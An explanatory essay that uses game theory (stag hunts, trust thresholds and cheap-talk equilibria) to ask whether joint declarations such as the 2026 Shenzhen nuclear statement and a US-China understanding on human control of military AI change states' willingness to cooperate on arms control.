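# Whether shared goal statements change states' willingness to cooperate on arms control and AI agreements

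## What a shared goal statement is and which estimates it could change

A shared goal statement is a text or announcement in which governments jointly name an outcome they all want, without taking on enforceable obligations. The best-known example is "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," which comes from the joint statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued at the end of their Geneva summit in November 1985. The leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five nuclear-armed members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), jointly affirmed it in January 2022. Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump reaffirmed it in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

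The Shenzhen declaration is close to a pure example of a shared goal statement. The nuclear passage is the last of four points in the full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), after UN reform, petroleum supplies and the International Criminal Court. It has two sentences. The first repeats the 1985 maxim, and in the second the three countries announce "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons." The leaders set no timeline for that dialogue and did not commit to cutting their arsenals, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

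Shared goal statements like this one matter more than they used to, if only because fewer arms control agreements remain. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the NPT review conference that year ended without consensus on an outcome document. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, recounts both events in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). People have long argued about whether declarations can serve any of the purposes of treaties. The argument tends to make no progress unless someone specifies which belief a declaration would have to change, and in which government.

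### The statement and its neighbors

A treaty binds its parties in law and usually sets limits that someone can count, as New START did. But *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) argues that without a world court to enforce it, an arms control treaty is itself cheap talk, meaning messages that bind no one and do not themselves alter the payoffs. If this is right, much of the difference between New START and the Shenzhen sentence is that New START is more precise. A state can visibly exceed a numerical limit, but almost nothing short of nuclear war would clearly violate the sentence.

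Governments can also make a political commitment to specific conduct, which has no legal force but describes something they do or refrain from doing. The *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022), published by the Biden administration, contains one, in which the five powers reaffirm that they target none of their nuclear weapons at each other or at any other state. The statement also includes the shared goal (no nuclear war) and a reminder of a treaty duty (Article VI of the NPT, on pursuing disarmament negotiations in good faith). Real documents mix these categories, so it is safer to classify sentences than whole texts.

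A unilateral pledge comes from one government. Winston Churchill's proposal of a "naval holiday" for 1913, a pause in the race to build Dreadnought battleships, was close to one, although it was more an offer than a promise. Germany took a hawkish line, and Britain and Germany never had a common position.

States may also share an interest that nobody has stated. In 1903 a British army memorandum weighed the case for a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent "a good deal of money" to be no better off. Its author favored building. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) reprinted the passage in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*,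 a classic article on why states arm against each other, and observed that the memorandum's author never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. The two empires may well have shared an interest in saving the money, but no one had stated it, even privately.

Some cases are borderline. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both versions. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has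 explained how the understanding would work. Both accounts include the aim of human control, which fits the definition of a shared goal, but only Bessent's includes the rule about major military actions. The nuclear declaration doesn't depend on one side's account, because the White House also issued it, as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), with the order of the countries reversed.

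### Two games that look alike

In the simplest model of the problem, two states each choose between restraint and arming, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Restraint means not building, deploying or using a capability that the rival could also build, deploy or use.

Jervis describes two versions, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which a group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well if everyone stays at their posts. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. For a state, the best outcome is that both it and its rival hold back from arming. The next best is to arm while the rival does not, then comes an arms race, and the worst is to hold back while the rival arms. In the prisoner's dilemma, the top two outcomes are swapped, so a state would most like to be the only one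 armed.

The table gives one state's payoffs in each game. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Game and own choice | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: arm | 8 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: arm | 11 | 4 |

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ here only in the payoff from arming against a rival that holds back, but that difference changes what a statement can do. A government that feels sure of its rival's restraint will also hold back in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it will arm, because arming yields 11 and holding back yields 10, so reassuring it achieves nothing. Baliga and Sjöström make the same distinction: talk before the choice can help in the stag hunt but is useless in the prisoner's dilemma. Real states, however, face each other year after year, and Jervis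 notes that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely can be analyzed much like a stag hunt, since each side would give up the power to cheat if the other did too.

### The trust threshold

Let *p* be the probability a government assigns to its rival's restraint. How high *p* must be for the government to hold back depends on two losses. The first, *w*, is what the government loses by holding back instead of arming when the rival arms. The second, *b*, is what it loses by arming instead of holding back when the rival holds back. In the stag hunt above, *w* is 4 (4 − 0) and *b* is 2 (10 − 8).

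The loss *w* is the damage from falling behind minus the money saved by not arming. The other loss, *b*, is the cost of the new weapons minus any advantage they would bring over an unarmed rival.

Holding back pays on average when the expected loss from needless arming is at least as large as the expected loss from misplaced trust:

*p* × *b* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *w*

Solving for *p* gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the other side's restraint at which restraint is the better choice:

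*p\** = *w* / (*w* + *b*)

Acharya and Ramsay (2013) use this form in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*. With *w* = 4 and *b* = 2, the threshold is 4/6, or 67%.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.0 on average, and arming is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4. So the government arms, even though it would most like both sides to hold back and thinks its rival probably will.

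Suppose the two governments now issue a shared goal statement, and it leads this government to raise its estimate of what mutual restraint is worth from 10 to 12. Arming against a restrained rival is still worth 8, so *b* is now 4 and the threshold drops to 4/8, or 50%. The government's trust in its rival is still 60%, but holding back is now worth 7.2 and arming 6.4, so it holds back.

A statement that only builds trust leaves the threshold at 67% and instead raises *p*, the probability that the government compares with it. If *p* goes from 60% to 70%, holding back is worth 7.0 and arming 6.8, so the government again holds back. An outside observer would see the same conduct in both cases. But if a spy scandal pushes trust back down to 60%, the government with the lower threshold keeps holding back, while the other returns to arming.

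The formula does not work for the prisoner's dilemma. There, *b* is −1 because arming against a restrained rival brings a gain, so the threshold comes out at 4/3, or 133%, which no level of trust can reach.

Crossing the threshold also doesn't guarantee peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, put the same rule in terms of mistrust. In their model each state might be facing a rival that arms no matter what, and peace is possible only if both sides put the chance of that at or below a cutoff. The cutoff equals one minus the trust threshold, so it is 33% in the first example and 50% in the second. Even when mistrust is well below the cutoff, mutual arming remains an equilibrium, because a state that expects its rival to arm does better by arming too. Both states also have to trust each other. A state that everyone knows to be peaceful will still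 arm if it mistrusts its rival enough, and a peaceful rival that foresees this will arm too. If a declaration reassures only one signatory, both will therefore still arm.

### Five ways a statement could matter

*p*, *w* and *b* are all officials' estimates. Jervis argues that decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from their actual vulnerability. So a statement could in principle change what states do without changing their weapons. It might do so through five channels.

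A shared goal statement could reveal intentions. Each government is unsure of the other's costs and motives, a situation that theorists call private values, and a rival that signs may look a little less like one that would arm regardless. This raises *p*. But an aggressive government can sign too. A costly signal, an act that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating, can avoid this problem. Kydd (2000) found in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that such signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation, but signing a two-sentence paragraph carries little risk.

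A shared goal statement could reveal information about a fact that both governments are unsure of, such as whether striking first gives an advantage. This case is called common values. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, the uncertain fact is the balance between offense and defense, which determines whether the two states are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The first half of the nuclear maxim, "cannot be won," is a claim of this type because it is about how a war would turn out. The second half, "must never be fought," is the goal. If each government's own studies suggested that a nuclear war cannot be won, and the statement let each learn what the other had concluded, both might lower their estimate of what superiority is worth. That would raise *b* on both sides, and each would have reason to raise *p* as well.

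A statement could also lead both sides to settle on one of several options without revealing anything. In a stag hunt, mutual restraint and mutual arming can each sustain themselves, so each side needs to know which one the other expects. Baliga and Sjöström accept that if both governments knew for certain they were in a stag hunt, they should be able to settle on restraint, perhaps after talking. A joint announcement in 1903 that neither empire would build toward Seistan would have disclosed no secret, but it would have presented the missing fourth option to the people doing the calculations. Jervis is more doubtful. His hunters can all know that they want the stag and still fail to get it, and talk can lower *p* as well as raise it, because a hunter who voices suspicion of the others makes them more likely to leave their posts.

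The fourth channel is a change in what a state wants. A government may come to value a world without an arms race for its own sake, or to care less about being ahead. Its forecasts stay the same but its ranking of the outcomes changes, which raises *b*. Outside observers would find it very hard to tell this apart from a change in the government's beliefs about the facts.

Finally, a statement could create an audience cost, which is the political damage a leader may suffer at home or abroad for breaking a public commitment. Suppose that in the first stag hunt, a leader loses 1 in standing for arming against a restrained rival but nothing for arming against a rival that also arms. The payoff of 8 falls to 7, *b* rises to 3, and the threshold falls from 67% to 57%.

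Channels that change only trust have no effect in a prisoner's dilemma. News about shared facts, a change in wants or a penalty for defection can do more, because each can turn *b* from negative to positive. For example, an audience cost of 2 would lower the payoff of 11 in the table's prisoner's dilemma to 9. Then *b* would be 1 and the threshold would be 80%, which is high but possible to reach.

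### The claim in three premises

The claim that shared goal statements make states more willing to cooperate needs all of the following to be true:

1. A statement changes an estimate, whether of the rival's restraint or of what the outcomes are worth.
2. The changed estimate changes conduct.
3. Both of these hold when the military stakes are high, so that a state that trusts wrongly could suffer grave harm.

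People who welcome declarations often state the first premise and leave the second unstated. In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* (2022), the former US energy secretary and the former senator called the five powers' 2022 text "an important foundation" for renewed efforts to reduce nuclear risk, and immediately turned to what leaders must now instruct their governments to do. Kimball (2022), writing for the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, asked whether the five had the will and the skill to act. He also noted that they had designed the statement partly to create a good atmosphere for the coming NPT review conference. This matters for the first premise because a rival learns less from a signature if governments sign to please third parties.

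Mint credits the 1985 Geneva statement with helping to create the diplomatic conditions for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and the START I treaty of 1991, but it also reports that Reagan had expressed a similar view in a 1982 address. So at least Reagan held the belief before the joint text existed and cannot have got it from the text. Gorbachev may still have learned something about Reagan from it. But governments tend to issue declarations when relations are already improving, and this selection effect makes it easy to credit a statement with cooperation that would have happened anyway.

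The second premise can fail even when the first is true. If the threshold is 67%, a government still arms after a statement doubles its trust from 30% to 60%, but a statement that raises another government's trust from 65% to 68% changes its decision. The effect on the decision therefore depends on how close the government was to the threshold beforehand, as well as on how much its trust rises. Commitment problems also affect *p*. As Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors, so *p* has to cover the rival's next government as well as the one that signed.

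The third premise is the hardest to grant because a larger *w* means a higher threshold, and officials can disagree widely about how large *w* is. In the American debate over a crash program for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the US margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. A joint declaration that might have satisfied the opponents would have done very little to reassure the advocates.

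## Whether costless statements can reveal a rival's intentions

Whether a government plans to hold back or cheat, it is better off if its rival doesn't arm. Either way, it has a reason to call itself peaceful, so a rival that understands this should learn nothing from the claim. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). He applied it even to a variant of the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they both cooperate. He wrote that their agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000).

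*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) illustrates the objection with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who each choose between hunting stag and hunting rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8, because she has the rabbits to herself. If Artemis tells Calliope she will hunt stag and expects to be believed, she has a good reason to do it, since 9 is better than 8. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. It would also be self-signaling if Artemis wanted Calliope to believe it only when it was true, but it fails this test. Even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because that raises her own payoff from 7 to 8.

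The objection depends on that extra 1. If a rabbit hunter caught the same amount whatever the other hunter did, Artemis would gain nothing by lying, and Calliope could believe her. This is rarely true of states, because weapons are usually worth more against a rival that lacks them. Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument strong but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the two hunters coordinate on the stag. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. But Artemis would want to be believed even if she planned to hunt rabbits, and Calliope has to be at least 87.5% sure that Artemis will hunt the stag before joining her is worth the risk.

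### What talk can convey when interests partly diverge

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a speaker can credibly convey to a listener who knows that their interests differ somewhat. The speaker knows something the listener doesn't and makes a statement about it, and the listener then makes a decision that affects both. In the model, the speaker never reports exactly what it knows, only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

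A country can sometimes be honest in vague terms when it would exaggerate an exact figure. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country asks an ally for military aid, and the ally thinks the country's true need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 billion dollars. The ally wants to send exactly what the country needs, but the country always wants 1 billion more than that. If the country had to give an exact figure, it would ask for 3 billion when it needed 2 billion, and the ally would learn to discount every request. Now suppose the country says only that its need is modest or great, and the ally sends 1.5 billion for a modest need and 6.5 billion for a great one. A country that needs 2 billion would like 3 billion. The smaller package is 1.5 billion too small and the larger one is 3.5 billion too large, so the country truthfully says its need is modest. Only countries that need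 more than 3 billion claim a great need, so each package matches the average need of the group that receives it. If the country wanted 2.5 billion or more above its need, the ally would learn nothing even from vague claims.

*A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford 1998) summarizes the general result. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more ranges the sender can distinguish, but the sender reveals everything only if the preferences are identical. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's words are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, so babbling remains possible even when their preferences are identical.

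Baliga and Sjöström constructed an equilibrium in which talk conveys some information between two states facing an arms decision. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* list a sender that always wants the same action from the receiver as a case where talk conveys nothing, and a state that always wants its rival to hold back seems to be such a sender. But in Sobel and Crawford's model the sender only talks and the receiver only acts, while each state in an arms decision does both. Because each state has to act, it also wants to know what its rival is about to do, and some states want to know this much more than others. Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium relies on that difference.

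### How a few aggressive states lead everyone to arm

Baliga and Sjöström use mutual restraint as the baseline, with a value of 0. A state that holds back while its rival arms loses *d*. Arming costs a state *c*, but if its rival holds back, the state also gains *µ* from being ahead. Their later article, *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), identifies *d* with fear and *µ* with greed.

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
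|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −*d* |
| Arm | *µ* − *c* | −*c* |

Each state knows its own *c* but not its rival's, so this is a case of private values. The cost includes more than money. A leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons has a lower *c*, and one who would rather spend on fighting poverty has a higher one. A state whose *c* is below *µ* arms whatever its rival does. The others are in a stag hunt. The 2004 model also assumes that *c* is always below *d*, so every state would rather join an arms race than face an armed rival without weapons of its own.

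The 2004 paper has no worked example, so the numbers and results below are illustrations of its equations. If *d* = 10, *µ* = 0.1 and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 9, only 1.1% of states have costs below 0.1 and will arm regardless. The other 98.9% all like mutual restraint best.

A state that thinks its rival will arm with probability *q* does better to arm itself if

*c* < *µ* + *q* × (*d* − *µ*)

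If only the 1.1% arm, the threshold on the right-hand side is 0.21. States with costs between 0.1 and 0.21 would have preferred mutual restraint, but they now arm as a precaution. This brings the share of states that arm to 2.3% and raises the threshold to 0.33, so states with costs up to 0.33 arm too. Every government can follow this reasoning and knows that its rival can too. After 24 such rounds, the threshold passes 9 and every state arms, so mutual restraint never happens without communication.

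Whether the spread goes all the way depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. Let F(*c*) be the share of states with costs below *c*. The condition is that

F(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every *c*

The condition requires that a state expect to lose at least its own cost, *c*, by staying unarmed if every state with lower costs arms. In the example, half of all states have costs below 4.5, so a state with a cost of 4.5 expects to lose 0.5 × 10 = 5 by staying unarmed. That exceeds its cost, so it arms. When the condition holds, every state arms however small *µ* is, as long as it is above zero.

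The condition fails if low-cost states are rare enough. If the share of states with costs below *c* were (*c*/9)², for example, only 25% of states would have costs below 4.5. A state with a cost of 4.5 would then expect to lose only 2.5 by staying unarmed, and the spread of arming would stop almost as soon as it began. The later article also allows for states that would not arm even against an armed rival. If costs in the example ran up to 12 instead of 9, fewer than 5% of states would arm. Restraint therefore collapses completely in the model only when moderately aggressive states are common and no state is willing to be the only one unarmed.

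The spread also depends on each state fearing the other. Baliga and Sjöström point out that it could stop if both sides knew one state's cost. In the example, a state that everyone knew to have a cost of at least 0.21 could hold back, and so could its rival, unless the rival was one of the 1.1%. This favors openness, even by one side, but the other side has to know the cost, not just hear a claim about it.

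### Who says "dove" and who says "hawk"

Suppose both states now announce "dove" or "hawk" simultaneously before deciding whether to arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if peaceful states say "dove" and aggressive states say "hawk," an arms race is certain, which is very close to what Aumann's objection implies. A state that is going to arm anyway will choose whichever word makes its rival more likely to hold back. If "hawk" identifies it as dangerous, its rival arms in self-defense, so it says "dove" instead. It would say "hawk" honestly only if that word were at least as good as "dove" at getting rivals to hold back, which is impossible unless no state ever holds back.

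The equilibrium that does work has three groups. Baliga and Sjöström call the states with the lowest costs very tough, those in the middle fairly tough, and the rest normal. Very tough and normal states both say "dove," and only the fairly tough say "hawk." What happens next depends on the pair of words:

- After two doves, normal states hold back and very tough states arm.
- After two hawks, neither side arms, because each has shown that it is not one of the states that arm regardless.
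- After one of each, both sides arm.

Two equations fix the boundaries between the groups. Write *L* for the cost that separates very tough from fairly tough states and *H* for the cost that separates fairly tough from normal ones:

[F(*H*) − F(*L*)] × *L* = [1 − F(*H*)] × *µ*

[1 − 2 × (F(*H*) − F(*L*))] × *H* = F(*L*) × *d*

The first condition describes a state choosing between saying "hawk" and saying "dove" in order to cheat. The left side is what it saves by not needing to arm when it meets another hawk, and the right side is what it would gain by arming against normal states that trusted it. The second condition describes a state choosing between saying "hawk" and being an honest dove.

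With *µ* = 0.1, *L* is 1.79 and *H* is 2.17, so 19.8% of states are very tough, 4.3% are fairly tough and 75.9% are normal. The next table gives the average payoff of each strategy for one state from each group when everyone else behaves as described. An honest dove holds back if its rival also says "dove," while a false dove arms whatever its rival says.

| State's cost of arming | Honest dove | False dove | Hawk |
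|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very tough) | −2.03 | −0.92 | −0.96 |
| 2 (fairly tough) | −2.07 | −1.92 | −1.91 |
| 5 (normal) | −2.20 | −4.92 | −4.79 |

Each state does best by following its equilibrium strategy. The normal state gains a lot, since without talk it would be in an arms race and lose 5. Weapons cost the very tough state little, so it prefers to look harmless and arm against a rival that doesn't. The fairly tough state finds honesty too dangerous but would rather not arm against everyone, so it gives up the chance to deceive in return for knowing exactly what its rival will do. But it prefers "hawk" to "false dove" by only about 0.01. The equilibrium is therefore fragile, at least with these numbers, because it depends on governments acting on such a small difference.

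In this equilibrium, a state that calls itself a dove does very little to show that it is not hostile. Hostile states say "dove" as readily as normal ones, and only the moderately tough states in between never say it. A state that hears "dove" should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that its rival is very tough slightly, from 19.8% to 20.7%.

Ruling those out is enough to stop arming from spreading. Without talk, once all states with costs up to 1.79 arm, those with costs up to 2.06 arm too, then the next group, and so on up to 9. After both sides say "dove," the possibility of facing a very tough state would still lead any state with a cost below 2.15 to arm, but no states between 1.79 and 2.17 remain, because they all said "hawk." The chance that the rival is normal has risen from 75.9% to 79.3%, just above the trust threshold of even the most nervous normal state. Statements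 that work this way reassure people about the other side's moderates but barely change their estimate of its extremists.

### How much restraint the example allows

The greater the gain from being ahead, the less talk achieves.

| *µ* | States that arm regardless | Both hold back | One side arms alone | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 58% | 30% | 12% |
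| 0.5 | 5.6% | 39% | 32% | 29% |

All three solutions also meet the paper's other requirements: *µ* is below *L*, normal states outnumber fairly tough ones, and the cost at which a dove is indifferent between arming and holding back after two doves is between *L* and *H*. When *µ* exceeds about 0.86, the two equations have no solution, so this kind of equilibrium no longer exists. At that threshold, a little under 10% of states arm regardless.

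Baliga and Sjöström's main theorem proves that the chance of an arms race can be brought as close to zero as one likes by making *µ* small enough. But the example shows that *µ* may have to be very small. Even when only about one state in 900 is certain to arm, nearly one pair in five fails to reach mutual restraint.

Raising *d*, the loss from being caught unarmed, from 10 to 100 lowers the highest *µ* that allows a solution from 0.86 to about 0.048. At *µ* = 0.1, where talk previously gave 58% mutual restraint, this equilibrium therefore disappears. At *µ* = 0.01 it survives, with 78% mutual restraint. More states then say "hawk" (11% instead of 1%), and cases where one side arms alone drop from 15% to about 1.5%. So when the harm from misplaced trust is very large, this sort of talk either doesn't work or works with much less cheating, depending on how greedy the states are.

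For each *µ* in the table there is a second equilibrium, in which close to half of all states say "hawk." It gives mutual restraint 50% of the time at *µ* = 0.01, 49% at 0.1, and 44% at 0.5, where the table shows 39%. A babbling equilibrium, in which every state arms, also exists for each of these values. The theorem therefore shows that costless statements can reduce the risk of an arms race, but not whether two particular governments will use them in a way that does.

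Baliga and Sjöström also identify two dangers their result doesn't cover. If governments fear attacking each other because of a false alarm, the problem is the warning system, which cheap talk can't fix. If striking first brings a large advantage, the states are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, where talk is useless. Both limits matter for the 1985 nuclear maxim because the maxim is about fighting a war, while the model is mainly about building weapons.

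### Hostile states sign too

Baliga and Sjöström show that no exchange of costless messages can expose the very tough states, which always arm. In any cheap-talk equilibrium where an arms race is not certain, these states must sometimes arm while a peaceful rival does not. They have no reason to reveal themselves, because the rival would then arm too. At *µ* = 0.1, about one time in five, a normal state that exchanges dove messages and doesn't arm finds that its rival has armed. It accepts that risk because the alternative is an arms race every time.

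The paper illustrates the difference with two British attempts at naval agreement with Germany. Baliga and Sjöström call the 1912 attempt, which included Churchill's offer of a naval holiday, a sincere dovish strategy, meaning that Britain made a friendly approach and intended to arm only if Germany did not appear friendly too. Germany responded hawkishly and both countries built warships, as the model predicts when a dove meets a hawk. In 1935 Britain tried much the same approach, Germany seemed more accommodating, and the two signed an accord that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. The British worried that Hitler's true strength was hard to assess, but felt that trusting him was a chance worth taking. Hitler did not intend to respect the accord and later abrogated it. In 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, said of the western powers, "They left us alone and let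 us slip through the risky zone."

A hostile state signed the 1935 accord even though it set a numerical limit, so precision alone doesn't keep such states from signing. Precision may still help a victim recognize hostile intentions sooner, but the model can't capture this benefit because its states choose only once.

These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Baliga and Sjöström chose them knowing how they had ended. A policy can also be beneficial on average even if it once led to disastrously misplaced trust. They also offer the 1963 test ban treaty as a possible case of two sincere doves, and cite Ronald Reagan as a hawk who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and later concluded successful arms control talks. The Reagan example fits the model less well, because a hawk in the model gets mutual restraint only if its rival has also said "hawk," and the paper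 doesn't show that the Soviet side spoke that way.

### A joint text that a state can refuse

In the model, each side speaks separately and hears what the other said. A shared goal statement, by contrast, is a single text that governments negotiate, and outsiders see either a text with every government's name on it or no text.

Baliga and Sjöström do not analyze this case, but their payoffs are enough to work it out. Suppose the text appears only if both states agree to it, and a failed negotiation leads both to arm. A state that refuses then gets −*c* for certain. A state that signs and arms anyway also loses *c*, but it gains *µ* whenever the other signatory holds back. Signing is therefore at least as good as refusing, and better if there is any chance the other signatory will hold back. Every state signs, so the signatures reveal nothing, and the spread begins again with the 1.1% who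 arm regardless.

The joint text removes a hawk's incentive to reveal itself. In the example, a state with a cost of 2 gets −1.91 by saying "hawk," because it occasionally meets another hawk and neither has to arm. If it can only block a text, it can't tell a hawk that would also block the text from a dove, and its payoff falls to −2.00. Signing and then arming gives it about −1.92, so it signs. Taken literally, the model implies that joint texts, the form governments actually use for shared goals, convey less than the model's two-word exchange.

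Real negotiations involve more than this, and some of what they add could restore information. A government can refuse in public and explain why, and a rival can reply just as bluntly, which is closer to two states saying "hawk." During drafting, a delegation that fights to remove a clause also gives the other side a hint about what its government wants to keep, even if the final text is bland. Participants learn more from the drafting than outsiders do.

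Pressure from third parties makes a signature less informative, since it gives peaceful and hostile governments alike an extra reason to sign. A signature reveals more when signing would hurt a hostile government in particular, perhaps because that government has promised its own officers military superiority, but then the statement is no longer costless.

### Costly reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that states reassure each other through costly signals. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out his model, which has only two kinds of state. A peaceful state gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting a rival that cooperates, 0 if both defect and −1 if it is exploited. A hostile state has the same payoffs, except that it gets 2 from exploiting a rival and 1 from mutual cooperation. The two states meet twice, and the stakes in the first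 meeting are *α* times the stakes in the second.

In the model, peaceful and hostile states lose equally if a rival exploits them, but only a hostile state gains by exploiting its rival. So a peaceful state is always somewhat more willing to risk cooperating first. In his 2000 article, Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

If *α* is too small, a hostile state cooperates in the first meeting in order to cheat in the second. If *α* is too large, a peaceful state doesn't dare to cooperate at all. Between those limits the first meeting sorts the two kinds completely. Let *t* be each side's initial trust, the probability it gives to the other being peaceful. With the payoffs above and *t* below 50%, the first meeting sorts them when

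2*t* ≤ *α* ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

*α* has to be between 0.67 and 2 when trust is one third, between 0.20 and 0.25 when it is 10%, and between 0.0200 and 0.0204 when it is 1%. Some value always works, which is the basis for Kydd's claim in a 2005 book that peaceful states can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with." But at 1% trust, two governments would have to agree almost exactly on how much each step was worth, which seems unrealistic.

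Offensive realists, who think that states have to assume the worst about each other, argue that friendly gestures either risk too little to be believed or are too dangerous to make. The formula shows that this isn't necessarily true, but suggests that it may often be true in practice when trust is very low. In laboratory tests of the model, Yoder and Haynes found that costly gestures built trust, though less than the theory predicts.

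Kydd's theory, like Baliga and Sjöström's, gives a government no grounds to think that a rival is harmless because it has signed a shared goal statement. Such a statement has an *α* close to zero, and at that level Kydd's hostile state cooperates at least some of the time while it waits for a bigger prize. Baliga and Sjöström's very tough state does the same when it says "dove," and so did Hitler in 1935.

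Kydd and Baliga and Sjöström differ about what can go wrong between peaceful states, and therefore about what talk can achieve. Baliga and Sjöström point out that in an earlier model of Kydd's, which has only two kinds of state, peaceful states have no reason to arm if greedy ones are rare enough, so a few hostile states don't set off a spiral. When trust is high, Kydd's states cooperate without talking, and when it is low, talk doesn't help them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, states vary by degrees, so even a nearly peaceful world can collapse into arming, but costless statements can prevent this. They accept that talk won't make a state trust a rival that is likely to arm regardless. Kydd's answer for that situation is a small, risky act. Yoder and Haynes point out that Acharya and Ramsay's model, in which talk fails, leaves out such acts.

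The acts Yoder and Haynes list from the literature include cutting military investment, passing up easy chances to expand and investing in mainly defensive technology. The Shenzhen declaration contains nothing like these, but the three governments could use the dialogue it announces to agree on a first step of the right size, such as each giving up a deployment that a hostile state would badly want to keep. Carrying out that step would provide the reassurance, and the declaration would have contributed by starting the talks in which they chose it.

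## Why military stakes can weaken or strengthen a shared statement

The stakes can be high because a state would be ruined if it trusted a rival that secretly armed, or because an arms race would ruin both sides. The first danger raises the trust threshold for cooperation and the second lowers it, so we can't tell whether a statement will matter just from knowing that the stakes are high.

### Deception and mutual disaster

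In the first stag hunt above, a state loses *w* = 4 by holding back when its rival arms and *b* = 2 by arming when its rival holds back. If a state caught unarmed would now lose a war, its payoff might drop from 0 to −20, which would raise *w* to 24. If instead the arms race itself became more dangerous, perhaps because of accidents, the payoff from mutual arming might drop from 4 to 1, which would lower *w* to 1. The last column shows what happens if a shared goal statement doubles *b*.

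| Situation | *w* | *b* | Trust threshold | Threshold if *b* doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stag hunt | 4 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| Deception costs more | 24 | 2 | 92% | 86% |
| Mutual arming is more disastrous | 1 | 2 | 33% | 20% |

In the original game, a statement that doubles *b* persuades a government with 60% trust to hold back. When being deceived does more harm, the same statement doesn't change that government's choice, and *b* would have to rise to 16, eight times its original value, to persuade it. When mutual arming is more disastrous, the government holds back without any statement.

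Nuclear weapons make it worse both to be deceived and left as the only unarmed state, and to be in an arms race. The threshold depends on the difference between these two payoffs, *w*, so if each falls by 20, *w* is still 4 and the threshold is still 67%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where *b* is negative, no amount of trust is enough to make a state hold back. Trust can even do harm in the game of chicken, where exploiting a restrained rival is the best outcome and mutual arming is the worst. Suppose exploiting a rival yields 11, mutual restraint 10, giving way 0 and mutual arming −5. A state then arms only if it is more than 83% sure that its rival will hold back, so a rival's promise of restraint, if believed, can give it a reason to arm.

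Repetition can make *b* positive again. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, has states play Baliga and Sjöström's arms game repeatedly and finds that the fear of setting off an arms race can offset the fear of falling behind. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, for example, a state gains 1 by arming against a restrained rival. If the rival responds by arming for good, the state gets 4 a year afterward instead of 10. If the state values each year half as much as the one before, all the later years together count as much as the first, so *b* is −1 + 6 = 5 and the threshold is 44%. This effect depends on the rival's willingness to retaliate. Balsgaard finds that a larger share of pacifist states makes cooperation less likely, because aggressive states have less to fear.

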